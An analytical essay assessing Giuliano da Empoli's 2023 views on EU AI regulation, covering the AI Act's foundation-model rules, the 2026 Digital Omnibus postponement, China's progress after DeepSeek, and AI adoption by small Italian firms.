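The Bocconi interviewer suggested that Europe had chosen to be a referee in AI rather than a player. Da Empoli replied that the EU has little choice, because national governments fiercely guard their control over industrial policy, such as subsidies for particular industries. The EU can therefore regulate the economy much more easily than it can invest in it.

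The EU has also been good at regulation. Other countries and multinational firms often adopt its rules, a tendency known as the Brussels Effect. A company that sells worldwide may find it cheaper to follow one strict set of rules than to make a separate product for Europe. Da Empoli's example was the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, and he said people had long expected the same to happen with AI if the EU regulated it first. In *The Future of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, an article for Bocconi's policy institute, Bassini and Pollicino (2023) also suspected that fear of losing a "global battle" over AI leadership had guided the negotiators.

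In da Empoli's account, generative AI upset this plan. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by its uses. A tool for screening job applications counted as high-risk and came with many obligations, while a spam filter came with almost none. The proposal had no rules for a model like GPT-4, which people can put to any use. Meanwhile, the United States was relying on executive orders and talks with companies, and promoting this approach through the G7. Da Empoli concluded that if the EU regulated the models too rigidly, it would slow innovation and hurt its own companies in international markets.

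His description fits the 2021 proposal better than the later drafts. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the December 2023 deal, reports that national governments agreed in December 2022 to extend some of the obligations for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI. The European Parliament went much further in June 2023. By the time da Empoli gave the interview, the governments and Parliament had both accepted some rules for general-purpose AI and were arguing about how strict to make them.

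The warning about European companies is also hard to reconcile with the Brussels Effect. Camera dei deputati's *Il regolamento UE in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024) explains that the AI Act applies to anyone who puts AI on the European market, wherever they are based, so an American developer selling in Milan has the same obligations as a European one. European developers would be at a disadvantage if their rivals could do without European customers, or if compliance cost small developers proportionally more than large ones. Both are possible, but da Empoli gave no estimate of the cost of compliance.

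### The fight over foundation models

France, Germany and Italy shared his worry. Their ministers met in Rome on 30 October 2023, and the three governments circulated a joint paper on 18 November. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they wanted a code of conduct for foundation models instead of rules in the law. Developers would publish a technical sheet for each model with its intended uses and the results of bias studies. The EU could impose sanctions only after repeated breaches. The three governments argued that the risks came from how people applied AI, not from the technology itself.

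This is close to da Empoli's position, and the governments also cited the G7. But in the interview he only warned against excessive rigidity and did not endorse self-regulation.

Parliament wanted binding obligations. The text it adopted in June, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, required developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, involve independent experts, and document any risks they could not remove. Developers of generative models would also have to design them not to produce illegal content. Brando Benifei, who discussed da Empoli's book at the Brussels presentation two months later, said in November that negotiators might break the deadlock by leaving the matter to a future AI body, but that he did not want this.

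Campaigners at Don't Spy EU also objected to self-regulation. In *Italy sides up with France and Germany against the AI Act*, they called it a threat to every citizen's digital rights and announced a letter from several non-profit organisations to the Italian government. They asked why Italy, which had many open-source software firms to protect, would side with two countries determined to protect their own big companies. They did not explain how binding rules would help the Italian firms.

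Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt (Oder), made a much better case in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023). He argued that exempting the models would simply shift the burden to the companies that build products with them. Economists who study law often recommend giving a duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, and here that is usually the model's developer.

A thousand companies might use recruitment software built on a model that tends to rank women's applications too low. If only uses are regulated, each company has to find and correct the same flaw, probably without seeing the data that caused it, whereas the developer could correct it once for everybody. This is a serious problem for da Empoli's position, because these companies would include small Italian firms of the kind he wants to help.

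Hacker also cited an estimate by The Future Society, a research organisation, that compliance would cost about 1% of the total cost of developing a model somewhat less advanced than GPT-4, or €500,000 for a model that cost €50 million. The estimate predates the final legal text, so it is only a rough guide, but it makes serious harm to European developers look unlikely.

Rules on uses are still necessary despite Hacker's argument. A developer can't foresee everything that people will do with a general-purpose model, and a hospital that uses one knows much more about its patients than the developer does. It makes sense to give both of them obligations, which is roughly what the negotiators did.

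### The compromise

Under the agreement of December 2023, every developer of a general-purpose model has to document how the model works, and developers of models with "systemic risk" have to do much more. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10^15 operations a second would reach this total in about 12 days.

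Parliament had wanted a lower threshold and the governments a higher one, of 10^26. At the time, only GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini exceeded 10^25. Hacker wanted to lower the threshold to 10^24 to include models such as GPT-3.5. Any such number will become outdated, because developers keep making smaller models more capable. The Commission can change the threshold or consider other criteria, such as how many people use a model.

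Innocenzo Genna, a lawyer who works in Rome and Brussels, reports in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* (2024) that some governments were still unhappy and discussed reopening the negotiations, but all the member states' representatives approved the text in February 2024. Genna thought the basic obligations were reasonable and would not seriously hold back new models. He was more struck by the Commission's freedom to decide which models pose a systemic risk, which he thought would let it run a real industrial policy. If he is right, the AI Act gave Brussels some of the power that da Empoli said national governments were keeping for themselves.

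### What the EU kept and what it postponed

The obligations for new general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers must give information to authorities and to companies that build on their models, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses a systemic risk, they must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes loss of control, cyberattacks and chemical and biological incidents among the risks these developers must address.

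The code that France, Germany and Italy wanted remains as a voluntary way to show compliance. Small firms that adapt a model also have some protection. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, only companies that significantly modify a model take on a developer's obligations.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can demand access to a model and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to hold more.

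The rules on high-risk uses have fared worse. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Negotiators agreed on it in May 2026, according to Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and it came into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed these rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

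The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that the burden of compliance was heavier than expected because of delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Under the new law, smaller firms can use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and so now can companies somewhat above the usual size limit for small and medium-sized firms, as the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

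But the EU also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and gave the AI Office powers to inspect companies' premises. Industry still wanted more than a delay. *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026), a statement from the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, called for a quick postponement followed by a separate review of the law's structural problems.

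Da Empoli was right that the AI Act could become a burden on European companies, but he worried about its rules for models, which took effect on schedule. The EU instead had to postpone the rules for uses, which were in the law from the start and which France, Germany and Italy had considered the right approach. The delay also makes the Act a less attractive example for other countries, so his doubts about another Brussels Effect look reasonable.

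No comment by da Empoli on the postponement has been found. His May 2026 article in L'Espresso is consistent with what he said in 2023, and nothing suggests he has changed his mind about regulation.

### Is China really held back?

Da Empoli also thought that generative AI favoured the United States over China. He told Bocconi that Chinese censorship limits the data that goes into a chatbot and therefore what comes out, although this matters less for software code. Most of the online text used to train models is in English, which he considered a great advantage for the United States. The Americans and their allies, especially Taiwan, also control the supply of the most advanced chips. But he thought weaker concern for privacy helped Chinese companies in AI that works with personal data.

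The first big challenge to this view came from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek. Dini's *Come DeepSeek ha riconfigurato la corsa all'intelligenza artificiale* describes DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models as at least as powerful as the main American ones, at a training cost of only $5.6 million. That figure excludes the company's other spending on developing them. Even so, a country with a serious handicap in generative AI should not have been able to come so close.

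Chinese companies have stayed close since then. They now make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, though these are some months behind the best American models. Censorship has evidently not prevented this. A chatbot that refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square can still draft a contract or summarise a report, which is the kind of work most companies pay for. The argument about English was weak from the start, since Chinese developers can train their models on English text too.

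His claim about chips was better supported. He said Chinese companies had not managed to get chips of the same standard from domestic suppliers. DeepSeek's low training cost suggests that good engineering can partly make up for this. But a company with more and better chips can use the same methods to train a larger model, so the shortage could still matter.

Copying may also have helped. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one.

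If OpenAI is right, DeepSeek depended partly on American models, which would support da Empoli's view that the United States leads. But distillation would also make that lead less valuable, because competitors could learn from each new American model soon after its release. Da Empoli correctly identified China's shortage of chips but overestimated how far it would hold Chinese models back.

### Can small Italian firms benefit?

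This competition is good for companies that only want to use AI, because it gives them capable models at low prices. Da Empoli's optimism about Italy depends on such companies. Most Italian firms are small and short of capital, so he thought a technology that needs little investment would suit them. He also expected them to change more easily than large companies, because fewer people make the decisions. He added that owners tend to think long-term, particularly in family firms.

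Da Empoli conceded the interviewer's objection about ageing owners and poor management, and said this was why he had ended the book with a proposal. Governments already subsidise technology and training, Italy mainly with money from Next Generation EU, the EU's pandemic recovery fund. He wants some public money to go to an earlier step, helping firms assess their technology and measure how far they are behind the leaders in their industry.

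For example, a furniture maker with thirty employees might want AI to forecast its orders. An assessment could show that half of its past orders exist only on paper and that competitors digitised theirs years ago. The firm would then know to digitise its records before buying software that needs them. This could also save public money, since the state would subsidise fewer unsuitable purchases.

The proposal is sensible but only partly answers the objection. The owners who most need an assessment may be the least likely to ask for one, and a report on what is wrong does not give a firm better managers. An assessment is also more useful to a manufacturer that needs a custom system than to an office that can try a chatbot for a month, so da Empoli would do best to aim the money at manufacturers.

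So far, smaller firms trail large ones in using AI. In a 2025 survey by Istat, Italy's national statistics office, about 16% of firms with 10 to 249 employees used AI, compared with about 53% of larger ones. The share of small and medium-sized firms using AI had roughly doubled in a year, but the gap with large firms had widened. Low costs and quick decisions have evidently not outweighed the advantages of size, such as specialist staff.

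In its summary of the book, I-Com also complained that Italy lacked a real AI strategy, with a long-term view and its own budget. The following summer, the government published a new strategy for 2024 to 2026, covering research, public administration, business and training. Parliament passed a national AI law, number 132, in September 2025. In *Commento all'art. 1*, a legal commentary on the law's opening article, Burelli (2026) explains that the law aims to promote responsible, human-centred use of AI and to seize its opportunities, which the government linked to making Italy more competitive.

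Camilla Burelli criticises the article for mostly repeating the aims of the AI Act, which already applies directly in Italy, and says this could mislead people about where their rights come from. She also questions why Italy legislated before the European rules fully applied, and suggests that media attention to AI may be one reason. The EU's later postponement put Italy even further ahead of the European timetable.

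The law does allow the state to invest up to €1 billion in companies working on AI, cybersecurity and related technologies, which goes some way towards the budget da Empoli wanted. But this is venture capital for companies that develop technology, so it would not pay for the furniture maker's assessment.
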